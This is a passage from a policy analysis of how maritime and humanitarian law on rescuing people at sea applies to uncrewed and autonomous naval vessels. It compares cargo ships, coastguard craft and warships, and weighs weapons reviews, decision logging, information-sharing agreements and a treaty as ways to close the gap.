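Supporters of a treaty argue that national policies are too vague and that armed forces are adopting the weapons faster than diplomats can discuss them. The United States has long replied that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that more accurate ones may spare civilians. It is right about the existing law, but that law does not specify how much an officer must know before launching a machine that will choose its own targets. States could agree on a requirement without banning accurate weapons. The ICRC noted that 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly resolution in October that called for negotiations on an instrument. That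 is many more than the roughly 100 that wanted binding rules in Geneva, perhaps because some of the 163 would accept only a voluntary instrument.

### Where rescue falls between the rules

The vessel that passed four people at dusk comes under a different mixture of rules in each setting.

| Rule | Cargo ship | Coastguard craft | Warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to assist, Article 98 of the Law of the Sea Convention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
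| Master's duty, SOLAS regulation 33 | Yes | Encouraged only | Encouraged only |
| MASS Code | Yes, voluntary until at least 2032 | No | No |
| Search after an engagement, Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention | No | If its state is at war | If its state is at war |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | No | Only if armed | Yes, but they concern attack |

Articles 98 and 18 apply to navies whatever kind of vessel they use, but the states that wrote these articles had crewed ships in mind. IMO has since set out what a crewless ship needs for rescue, but only for merchant shipping. The Geneva talks on military machines deal with how a weapon selects and attacks a target, not with what happens to the people it leaves in the water. A navy may give its officers more precise instructions in its own manuals, but those bind only that navy.

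The MASS Code does not apply to warships, naval auxiliaries or other government ships on non-commercial service. A navy's boat with nobody on board may not qualify as a warship, because the Law of the Sea Convention requires a warship to have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The boat would still be exempt under one of the other categories.

### Four ways to close the gap

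A navy could start by adding rescue to its weapons reviews. This needs no new treaty, and the reviews take place while engineers can still change the design. Article 36 already supports this in part, because it covers every rule of international law that binds the state. One such rule forbids submarines and surface warships from sinking an ordinary merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. A reviewer assessing an uncrewed boat for attacks on merchant ships should therefore ask how the boat could get a ship's crew and passengers to safety.

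The objection is that Article 18 requires a search after an attack on a warship but does not forbid the attack. A reviewer could lawfully approve a boat that carries no rafts because another vessel might rescue the survivors. The review should then have to state what kind of vessel that would be and how quickly it could arrive, so that rescue is not simply assumed. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders would still have to trust the navy.

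Better records would help investigators whichever rules applied, although they would not rescue anyone by themselves. The Code's requirement to log automated decisions is a good model, and a navy could extend it to sightings below the alert threshold. The data tapes from the USS Vincennes, which contradicted the crew's memories of a descending airliner, show the value of such records. Naval officers can object that a captured log would reveal how well their sensors work. Encrypting the log or sending it ashore when it is safe to transmit reduces this risk, but neither preserves the record if a one-way drone destroys itself while out of contact.

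Its main use might be to find failures that no person noticed. Incident reports normally start with someone who knows something went wrong, and in this example only two survivors knew. After each mission, a navy or coastguard could run the stored video through its software again with a lower threshold and have people check the extra sightings. If the video was less than a few hours old, the navy or coastguard could still send help. Otherwise it would at least learn how often its vessels pass people by.

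Sharing the results with other countries is harder. Shipowners fear lawsuits, and navies do not want an enemy to learn that their boats cannot detect swimmers at dusk. A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea is a useful precedent. Under it, their navies exchanged information about collisions and met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters. This did not require much trust, because both sides wanted to avoid an accident that could start a war. A similar arrangement for survivors would give each navy a reason to report, as long as each still had sailors at sea who might need the other's help.

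A treaty would bind states more firmly, but it is the slowest of the four. The experts in Geneva have until 2028, any party can block the result, and IMO's binding code for cargo ships may not be in force until 2036. According to InfoCom, some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a separate process outside the convention. States used such processes to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on naval drones that the largest navies did not join would fail to cover many of the most important vessels.

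A rule on rescue may be easier to agree on than a rule on attack, because no state would have to give up a weapon. It could require a state that sends autonomous weapons against crewed ships to arrange beforehand who will look for survivors, and to record what was done. Governments that accept Article 18 would find it awkward to object in principle, though they could still object to the cost.
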